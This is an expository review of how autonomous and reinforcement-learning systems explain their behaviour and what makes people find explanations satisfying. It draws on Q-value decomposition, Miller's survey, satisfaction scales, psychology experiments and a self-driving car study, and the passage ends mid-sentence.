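# How autonomous systems explain their behaviour, and why people find some explanations more satisfying than others

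## What has to be explained, and how explanations are judged

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own sequence of actions without a person approving each one. The usual examples are self-driving cars, delivery robots and programs that play video games. People who ride in these machines, work next to them or are responsible for their mistakes often want to know why a machine did a particular thing. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to answer that question, and a fairly new branch of the field deals with machines trained by trial and error. Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers for *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that researchers had not agreed on how to classify them.

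Suppose a robot carries parcels in an office building. Two corridors lead from the mail room to the laboratory, and the robot takes the longer one. Someone watching asks why.

### What the robot has learned

The *state* is the information the robot has at a given moment, such as its position and sensor readings. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as turning left. After each action, the robot arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number its designers have assigned to the outcome, such as 10 for delivering a parcel and 0 for an ordinary step. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, here the whole trip from the mail room to the laboratory.

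In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts the policy over many attempts so that it collects more reward. Nobody writes reasons into the policy. In most recent systems, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and reading the parameters does not reveal any reasons either.

What training tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

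Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a point that arrives one step later is worth 0.95 of a point now. The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect, on average, after taking that action and then following the policy π:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Many agents (the field's word for systems that act) simply take whichever action has the highest Q-value. A common way of learning these values, Q-learning, corrects the current estimate after every step:

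Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Each update adjusts the number for the current state using the best number from the next state. That number already reflects the one after it, and so on to the end of the trip.

### What one number leaves out

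Suppose delivering the parcel earns 10 points on arrival and γ is 0.95. The long corridor takes eight moves, so the reward is discounted seven times, and turning into it has a Q-value of 10 × 0.95⁷, or 6.98. The short corridor takes five moves, which would give 10 × 0.95⁴, or 8.15. But a fire door halfway along is locked one time in four, and a locked door ends the attempt with no reward. The Q-value of turning into the short corridor is therefore the average, 0.75 × 8.15, or 6.11.

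The robot took the longer route because that route scored 6.98 and the short corridor scored 6.11. This explanation is true but useless to the person who asked, because it leaves out the fire door. If a wet floor that took off 2.04 points at the first step replaced the door, the corridor would still score 6.11, so two quite different buildings can produce the same pair of scores.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Both routes earn 4 points in total, but with a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. They differ only because the drone collects the coins one by one along the way but reaches the chest at the end. The Q-value is the sum of the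 expected discounted rewards, and the individual rewards can't be recovered from that sum. Towers and colleagues therefore retrain the agent's network to output the rewards as a list: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for down, and four zeros followed by 3.26 for up. A program can then use the lists to explain that the lower route brings rewards sooner.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves the same limit, using a tiny world with two possible first moves. Each leads to a different middle state, and from either middle state the best next move earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so that value cannot reveal which path lies behind it. Yau and colleagues argue that running the trained agent in a simulator would not solve this, because its behaviour there can differ from the experience that shaped its estimates. They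 instead keep a tally, during training, of the future states that each Q-value is based on. In blackjack, the tally of a badly trained agent showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because its estimates put too much weight on going over 21.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

Much of XAI developed around classifiers, programs that take one input, such as an image, and return one label, such as "spider". At any single moment a learned policy resembles a classifier, since it takes a state and returns an action, and methods built for classifiers do run on it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge this and describe what such methods miss.

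In one example, an agent in a small grid must pick up a key, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. The agent moves right, and a user asks why. One good answer is that the agent had already picked up the blue key. Another is that it is heading for the blue lock, several moves ahead. A third is that the way to the right is faster, and the policy favours speed over safety. A method that only highlights parts of the current picture has trouble conveying a past event, a future goal or a trade-off.

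Reward adds to the difficulty because it comes late. Moving right earns nothing in itself, and only makes sense as part of a plan that ends at the lock. Nobody has labelled the correct corridor for the parcel robot at each junction, whereas the spider picture can be checked because its training data came with labels. The robot gets only a score, and a trip with a good score may still contain some poor moves. A researcher can't go through every case either, since, as *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes, the possible combinations of states and actions are not known in advance and are difficult to cover.

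### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as the robot's turn outside the mail room. A *global* explanation covers its overall behaviour, such as avoiding corridors with doors that may be locked. Saulières treats a single trajectory as a separate thing to explain, which is sensible because people often ask about a whole trip.

Explanations also differ in whether they cite a cause or a purpose. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) takes this distinction from Aristotle and illustrates it with the question of why a pen contains ink. "Because someone filled it" is a *mechanistic* explanation, which cites the prior events or conditions that brought the thing about. "Because pens are for writing" is a *teleological* explanation, which cites a purpose. Miller also discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separates the questions "how come?"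 and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because someone designed them to roll.

Learned policies fall somewhere between planets, which have no purpose, and ball bearings, which are designed for one. The mechanistic explanation of the parcel robot's route is that on earlier attempts it met the locked door and received no reward, so the updates lowered the Q-value of the short corridor. The teleological explanation is that it took the long corridor in order to be sure of delivering the parcel. People are used to explanations of the second kind; Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations refer to intentions. But the designers wrote a reward, not this purpose, into the system, and training produced a habit. The purpose is an observer's interpretation,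 which may be a fair summary of what the policy does but still needs to be checked.

### "Why not?" and "what if?"

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this action and not that one?". *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's standard that a good answer gives a causal difference, which in the robot's case is the fire door. A causal difference is something that helped to cause what happened and has no counterpart in the history of what did not happen.

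A *counterfactual explanation* states how things would have gone if something had been different. In work on classifiers, the phrase has a narrower, practical sense. Gajcin and Dusparic describe it as an explanation of how an input could change so that the model makes a different decision. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan learns what to change before applying again.

Contrastive and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse. "Why didn't the parcel robot take the short corridor?" is contrastive, because it compares the robot's action a with another action a′ in the same state s. "What would it have done if the fire door had been propped open?" is counterfactual, because it compares the policy's choice in s with its choice in a different state s′.

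Many papers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably, but *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) and *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) both warn that the terms are not synonyms. Winikoff (2026), in a footnote to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, says that a contrastive question asks why the agent did something it actually did, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something it did not do. By contrast, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, call "why not?" questions inherently counterfactual.

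They have a point, because working out the contrast usually means imagining the other action. To explain why a vehicle drove down road A, Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, suppose that it did not, look for something undesirable in the result, such as a longer journey, and give that as the reason. So a counterfactual calculation can supply a contrastive answer. But someone who asks a contrastive question still wants to know something different from someone who asks a counterfactual one. A list of changes that would have sent the robot down the short corridor may be a poor reply to someone who only wants to know what was wrong with that corridor.

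In Miller's vocabulary, the event that happened is the *fact*, and the outcome the questioner had in mind instead is the *foil*. Miller uses "counterfactual" only for the imagined case in which a cause is missing.

### Miller's argument from the social sciences

Miller's survey, published in a journal in 2019, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller criticised AI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. Miller argued that they are poorly placed to judge this because the people who understand a model best know the least about what a layperson needs.

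The survey's central finding is that why-questions are contrastive, even when the questioner doesn't state the alternative, or foil. Miller's example is a woman called Elizabeth who opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well. The contrast also makes explaining easier. The six legs are enough to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", whereas a full account of why the picture counts as a beetle would also have to mention eyes, wings and the absence of a stinger.

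People also pick one or two of an event's many causes as the explanation. Their choice is biased in several ways, including towards whatever was abnormal. The parcel robot's trip depended on a charged battery and a dry floor, but nobody would give those as the reason for the detour. Miller adds that people find statistics alone not very satisfying. A listener who is told "The short corridor fails in 25 per cent of cases" still wonders why until someone mentions the door.

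Explanation is social. One party passes knowledge to another, and a good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows. Miller draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which are roughly to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

Miller therefore made some fairly specific requests of AI researchers. Printing a chain of causes does not count as explaining, because most people cannot use it. A system should find out or infer the foil, then report only the difference between the two cases rather than give a complete account of each. It should keep track of what it has already told the user and be ready for follow-up questions. It may also need a separate, simpler model of its own decision-making, used only for explaining.

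Parts of the argument are unsettled. The survey reports that two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, reject the idea that every why-question has a hidden foil, because some people are just curious how a thing came about. Much of the evidence comes from people explaining human behaviour or ordinary events. Miller argues that it carries over to machines, partly because people treat machines as human-like, but this still needs to be tested, and experiments on everyday explanations are only a start.

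Two suggestions in Miller's survey could make explanations less truthful about the system. Miller acknowledges that a simplified model made for explaining may only approximate the real one. He also says that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better than the true cause when the aim is to win a user's trust. Elsewhere, Miller distinguishes explanation from *justification*, which means telling people why a decision was good without describing how the system reached it. A convincing substitute for the true cause closely resembles justification, and a user could not easily detect the substitution.

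### Four measures

Researchers judge explanations by at least four different standards, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

*Faithfulness* is how correctly an explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) relays a classification that places it among the measures that need no users, because researchers compare the explanation with the system. One common technique trains a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, to imitate a neural network, and then explains the network by reading the tree. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a case in which the tree played worse than the network it copied, so its explanations were correct about the tree but not necessarily about the network. Even a perfect copy could give an unfaithful explanation, because a rule can predict every action and still name the wrong cause.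 For example, if a robot takes the long corridor whenever the fire door is locked, and the door happens to be locked only on weekdays, the rule "it takes the long corridor on weekdays" might fit every trip even though the locked door is the cause.

*User accuracy* is how often people who have seen an explanation correctly answer questions about the agent, such as what it will do next or what goal it pursues. It tests their *mental model*, the internal picture of the agent that they use to predict its behaviour. The questions must be new. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's point that people do not demonstrate understanding by repeating facts they have just heard, and that a fair test asks them to draw inferences from those facts.

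The literature uses "accuracy" for both of these measures, which causes much confusion. Madumal and colleagues, for instance, use "task prediction" both for how well their explanation model predicts the agent's actions and for how well human participants do. A high score on the first measure does not show whether people understood anything. "Accuracy" can also mean how often the system is right, so readers have to check each time whose answers the researchers scored.

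*Explanation satisfaction* is people's own rating of an explanation. The most detailed account of how to measure it comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, who define it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, and users mark each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Slightly shortened, the statements are:

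1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

The scale began with nine statements. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, how essential each one was. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing. Answers to the remaining items were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was 0.86.

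The evidence that the scale can distinguish good explanations from bad ones is much weaker. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how a cruise control works. Experts had written the good versions, and the research team wrote bad ones that were sparse, partly irrelevant and in places false. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p < .08). The 42.75 average exceeds the maximum of 40 for eight items scored from 1 to 5, so the raters must have used a different version of the form or added up the scores differently. Scores for the bad versions also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 11.46 against 3.40, which suggests that some raters scored them quite highly.

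According to one of the bad explanations, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the route that earlier hurricanes from the same spot took most often. This is wrong, but it is clear and seems complete, so a reader who knows nothing about weather models has no reason to rate it poorly. A rating can show that an explanation was too thin or did not help with the task, which is useful because people may ignore an explanation they dislike. It cannot show that the explanation was true or that the reader understood it. The first item asks people only to report their understanding, not to demonstrate it, and a later experiment with agents that play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man found that ratings and user accuracy diverged.

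People's ratings of an explanation's different qualities may not be independent measures. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for overall satisfaction and for seven other qualities, including completeness, feasibility and trust. Most of the ratings rose and fell together. Perhaps complete explanations really are more trustworthy, but it is just as possible that people form one general impression of an explanation and base every rating on it.

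*Trust* is an attitude towards the system, and *reliance* is how people act on that attitude. Hoffman and colleagues measure trust with a separate questionnaire, with items on whether the system is predictable, reliable and efficient, and advise using it only after people have had considerable experience with the system. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it, so a good explanation of a bad system ought to lower trust. Ideally, people show *calibrated reliance*, which means they rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A supervisor with calibrated reliance lets the parcel robot take its detour on most days, but sends it down the short corridor when the fire door is visibly open.

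Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that these measures are linked, with good, satisfying explanations leading to a better mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and then to better performance by person and machine together. Any of these links could fail. Shymanski et al. report an argument that the early links are weak, because neither people's ratings nor tests of their mental models predict well how much an explanation helps a human-machine team. On this argument, researchers who care about the team's results should measure them directly.

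## What makes everyday explanations satisfying

Psychologists have studied what people like in explanations generally, using invented diseases, questions about history and law, and household objects such as zips. Their results matter for the satisfaction scale because a feature that raises an explanation's ratings without making it truer could also raise the ratings of a machine's explanations.

### One cause or two

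In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine they were doctors on the planet Zorg, with an alien patient who had sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. Asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 per cent of students chose the single disease over the pair.

Preferring the single disease may be reasonable, because if all three diseases are equally rare, catching one is more likely than catching two. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 268 had the second disease and 280 had the third. If aliens catch the diseases independently, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 of them have both of the more common diseases, which makes that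 combination twice as likely as the single disease. Even so, 67 per cent of the students who saw these numbers found the single disease a more satisfying explanation.

Lombrozo ran eight versions, with 18 students in each. Five of them appear here:

| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens expected to have the pair | Students who chose the single disease | Share predicted by a fourfold bias |
|---|---|---|---|
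| 50 | 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% | 78% |
| 50 | 73 | 61% | 73% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% | 29% |

The last column comes from Lombrozo's summary of the results. As a group, the students took proper account of the numbers but began with a bias of about four to one in favour of the simpler explanation:

odds of choosing the single disease = 4 × P(single disease) / P(pair)

When the pair is twice as likely, the formula gives odds of 4 × ½, or two to one, against a student preferring it, which means 67 per cent would choose the alternative. The pair has to be about four times as likely before half the students prefer it, though the four is an estimate with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

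Weak arithmetic does not account for the bias. Most of the students (69 per cent) correctly solved a separate problem that needed the same multiplication, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair. Giving people the result of the multiplication did reduce the bias. In the version with 73 expected cases, Lombrozo told a new group that about 73 aliens had both diseases, and the share choosing the single disease fell from 61 to 17 per cent. When she asked another group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving the figure of 73, the share fell only to 46 per cent, which was not a significant change.

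The preference also affected what people remembered. In a further experiment, 108 students watched a slide show of aliens taking tests for each disease, chose an explanation, and then estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease affected about 7 per cent of aliens. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8 per cent. When the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 29 and 10 per cent. The second difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the result was clear when the two versions were combined. Lombrozo concludes that the students' choice of explanation probably distorted their estimates, rather than the reverse, because they overestimated only when the single disease was an unlikely answer.

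### More causes and more detail

The Zorg problems are tidier than most real explanations. Another group of psychologists took 24 explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer one another's questions in simple language. The questions were about history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 people read one explanation and rated its quality and 20 other attributes.

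More complex explanations did better, although the researchers had expected simpler ones to. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, quality correlated at 0.49 with complexity, 0.64 with the number of separate causes and 0.60 with the number of words. Longer explanations may have done better partly because they were better written, since length no longer predicted quality once the researchers allowed for how articulate each explanation seemed.

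Explanations from a forum differ in many ways, so the same group ran a controlled test with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population kept rising despite the one-child policy. Explanation A was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Explanation B was that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third version joined A and B. Each person saw one version per question, and 75 of the 90 gave the joined versions a higher average rating than the separate ones. The joined version did not score below either of its parts on any of the six questions, even where it contained more causes than readers had said beforehand a good answer should have.

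One explanation in this test attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, but the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The researchers suggest that readers who are not asked whether a cause is real may assume it is.

In a much larger project, published in 2023, members of the public wrote and rated thousands of answers to "why?" questions in several subject areas. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether an answer described either a function or a mechanism, so no single type of explanation accounted for what people liked.

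### How both preferences can hold

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, separates two things that an extra cause does to an explanation. For an explanation E and an event D,

P(E | D) ∝ P(E) × P(D | E)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(E), the prior, is how likely the explanation was before the event. P(D | E), the likelihood, is how strongly one would expect the event if the explanation were true. Adding a cause lowers the prior, because more things have to be true, but it can raise the likelihood.

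Suppose the parcel robot is late. Its battery is low on 10 days in 100, and it is late on half of those days, so the probability of a low battery and a delay is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. On 3 days in 100 the battery is low and the corridor is also crowded, and then the robot is late 95 per cent of the time, so the probability of both causes and a delay is 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285. An explanation that cites only the low battery is therefore more likely to be true. But the two causes together make the delay seem almost inevitable, and someone who assumes that both are present will probably find them more satisfying.

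The two experiments emphasised different halves of the formula. On Zorg the diseases always caused their symptoms, so the likelihood was already 1 and a second disease could not raise it. Readers of the forum explanations did not have to work out which causes were real. If they had been judging how likely the text was to be true, they could not have rated a joined explanation above both its parts, since it is true only if both parts are. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe people as using two opposed rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of a good fit to the evidence.

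*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults to see how a problem's causal structure affects people's preference for explanations with a single cause. The preference was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain. It was modest when there was one effect and the two causes could produce it only together. Under a third structure, people favoured the more complex explanation.

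*Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (Lim, 2018) makes another proposal, called "complexity matching", that people want an explanation about as complex as the thing it explains. This fits the finding that readers expected several causes for China's population growth before reading anything. It fits less well with the high ratings for joined explanations that went beyond what those readers had asked for.

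People's purposes also affect how satisfying they find an explanation. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three studies in which people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the inferences their current task required. A technician repairing the parcel robot and an office worker waiting for a parcel could therefore reasonably rate the same explanation quite differently.

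### Irrelevant neuroscience

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes a well-known set of experiments from 2008 by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. Participants read about a psychological phenomenon and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the result. Half of each kind also included neuroscience that explained nothing. An invented example of a bad explanation with neuroscience is "People forget names because the brain's memory circuits fail to retrieve them", which restates the forgetting and mentions the brain.

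The first experiment tested 81 novices, and later ones tested other groups. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts, which psychologists call the *seductive allure* effect. But *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the neuroscience mainly translated information already in the description.

Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, so length could have been the real cause. Weisberg and two colleagues tested this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. Among 322 people, length and neuroscience each independently raised an explanation's score. Another 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

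Other researchers doubt how general the effect is. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that most attempts to replicate the early findings on neuroscience text and brain images had failed. In its two experiments, people who read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study judged the study sound when its outcome agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it did not. These results may limit the effect more than they refute it. People have strong views on many topics in the news, but few have any prior view on the sort of laboratory finding that Weisberg used, so a reference to the brain can more easily influence how they judge it.

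### Empty reasons

An explanation can also be phrased as a reason but give no information. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) calls such a reason *placebic*. At a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and the rest heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

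| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were habitually agreeing to small favours when given a reason, without attending to what the reason was. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference, which suggests that people listen more carefully when more is asked of them. The evidence for this is weaker, because the advantage of the real reason fell just short of statistical significance.

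The small-favour result depends on five more people out of 15 saying yes, and it has not held up well. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports three further studies at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". If people noticed only that a reason was given, the two reasons should have worked equally well. The other two studies, with 42 and 96 people, included requests from the original experiment but did not reproduce its result.

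People may let a stranger use the photocopier without finding the stranger's explanation satisfying. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant to machines because it tested explanations of a program's recommendations. Participants imagined that their mother was considering a nutrition plan for a healthier diet, and used a prototype program that recommends food. One group received no explanation of the recommendations, another an empty explanation, and a third a real one. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. However, the experiment had only 30 people across the three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

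Later results are mixed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. Some saw what the researchers call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the system reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. In their review of earlier work, Shymanski et al. describe one experiment in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. Empty explanations evidently don't work on everyone, and perhaps they work less well when they come from a machine.

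Testing people's understanding separates real explanations from empty ones more clearly. When Shymanski et al. used chess puzzles to teach people, those given explanations they could act on did significantly better on tests than those given empty ones.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

So far the fault has been in the explanation. People can also be wrong about how much they understand before anyone explains anything to them, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002. They called the error the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

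1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, with a causal chain linking the steps.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
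5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it than before. This could be partly because they were generally overconfident and became more modest as the session went on. But they overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so something about mechanisms misleads people. Other researchers have found the same overestimate in children and in expert adults.

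People probably make this error partly because they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that when people are asked how well they understand a zip, they may answer the easier question of whether they can use one, which almost everyone can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about.

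In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also exposed people's illusion that they understood an unrelated one. Perhaps failing to explain how a zip works makes people doubt their understanding in general. If so, people who rate their understanding lower afterwards have not always found a specific gap in what they know.

This illusion is a problem for satisfaction questionnaires. People who rate the statement "I understand how the system works" are judging their own understanding, which Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated at first.

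### How far to trust the feeling of understanding

Some researchers regard the feeling of understanding as a useful guide, because people ask questions when they lack it and find it rewarding when they get answers. Studies of curiosity fit this view. People are more curious about a "why?" question when they expect to learn something useful from the answer, and more satisfied by explanations that seem to support useful learning. The feeling also seems to depend on an explanation's real merits. Among the forum explanations, quality ratings correlated at 0.82 with how well the parts fitted together and at −0.65 with gaps.

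The philosopher J. D. Trout disagrees, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites his work for the point that a sense of understanding is often unconnected to an explanation's accuracy. The paper also lists supporting findings, such as that people accept explanations by purpose for natural events that have no purpose, and like an explanation better when it includes an uninformative label for the phenomenon. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) also separates understanding from the sense of it, and argues that scientists may be subject to the same illusion as everyone else.

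The Zorg experiments partly support both sides. Choosing one disease over two as the explanation is sensible when nothing is known about how common the diseases are, and most students gave up that choice once they saw how many aliens had both. But more than a third still chose one disease when having both was ten times as likely, and those who kept an unlikely explanation went on to misjudge the evidence.

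The evidence from the forum explanations favours Trout's side. Readers can tell from the text alone whether an explanation is coherent and free of gaps, but not whether China's death rate fell, and a coherent explanation can still give a false cause. Articulate writing, which has no bearing on truth, correlated with quality at 0.79, almost as strongly as coherence did. The neuroscience experiments also support Trout's side, although people who could compare two explanations side by side usually recognised the better one.

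The illusion of explanatory depth complicates the claim that the feeling of understanding motivates inquiry. Someone who already feels that they understand a zip has no reason to look inside it, so the feeling that rewards inquiry can also prevent it. The feeling does respond to evidence, because people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain. But they had to try first, just as Lombrozo's students needed someone to show them how many aliens had both diseases.

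## Self-driving cars: purposes, causes and counterfactuals compared

Driving is a good subject for comparing kinds of explanation because most adults know enough about it to explain what a car did and to notice when an explanation is poor. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations by purpose, explanations by prior cause and counterfactuals. One group of people wrote the explanations and another group rated them.

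### Writing and rating the explanations

The writers were 54 people in the United States. Each watched seven of 14 short animations, seen from above, in which one car was blue. In one scene the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. In another it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road from behind a truck, just before a child appears. The researchers told the writers where the car was going and gave them four prompts for each scene:

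- **Descriptive:** describe what the car did.
- **Teleological:** explain why it took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal".
- **Mechanistic:** explain how things in the scene influenced it to take these actions.
- **Counterfactual:** describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

Half the writers read about a "self-driving car" and the other half about a "car". After removing unusable answers, the researchers had 361 descriptions and 986 answers to the other three prompts.

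A separate group of 382 people rated only those 986 answers. Each rater watched one scene, without learning the car's destination, and read 13 explanations of it. For each explanation, they marked on five-point scales how much it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned. Finally, they used four of the eight statements in Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale to rate whether the explanation was satisfying, had sufficient detail, seemed complete and let them judge when to trust the car. The ratings for satisfaction, detail and completeness were so highly correlated (above 0.8) that Gyevnar and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

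These explanations all describe the scene with the pedestrian crossing. Those in quotation marks are in the writers' own words, and the others are shortened.

| Prompt | Explanation | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological | It did this to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe. | 4.80 |
| Teleological | "This was the logical way to stay on the main road." | 3.33 |
| Teleological | "It just followed the directions." | 2.06 |
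| Mechanistic | The waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down. | 4.78 |
| Mechanistic | "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing." | 2.00 |
| Counterfactual | Without the pedestrians, it could have sped up at once instead of stopping. | 4.33 |
| Counterfactual | "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." | 2.13 |

### What the raters preferred

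On average, raters preferred answers to the mechanistic and teleological prompts over answers to the counterfactual ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenes, explanations and raters, the advantage was 0.10 for mechanistic prompts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 for teleological ones (0.05 to 0.13). These differences are small compared with those between writers' answers to the same prompt, which in the crossing scene were rated up to more than two points apart.

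Longer explanations got higher ratings, as they did on the Reddit forum. Counterfactuals got low ratings even though they were the longest of the three kinds, at about 25 words on average, and their ratings rose less with length. The other two kinds still got higher ratings when Gyevnar and colleagues adjusted for length and sentence complexity.

The paper's main claim is that perceived purpose was the best predictor of an explanation's quality. The more a rater thought an explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher its quality score tended to be, whichever prompt the writer had answered. The researchers compared the predictors by removing them from the model one at a time and checking how much worse it fitted the ratings, using the Akaike information criterion, where a lower number means a better fit. The figure was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without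 road layout and traffic laws, and 14,108 without the actions of other road users.

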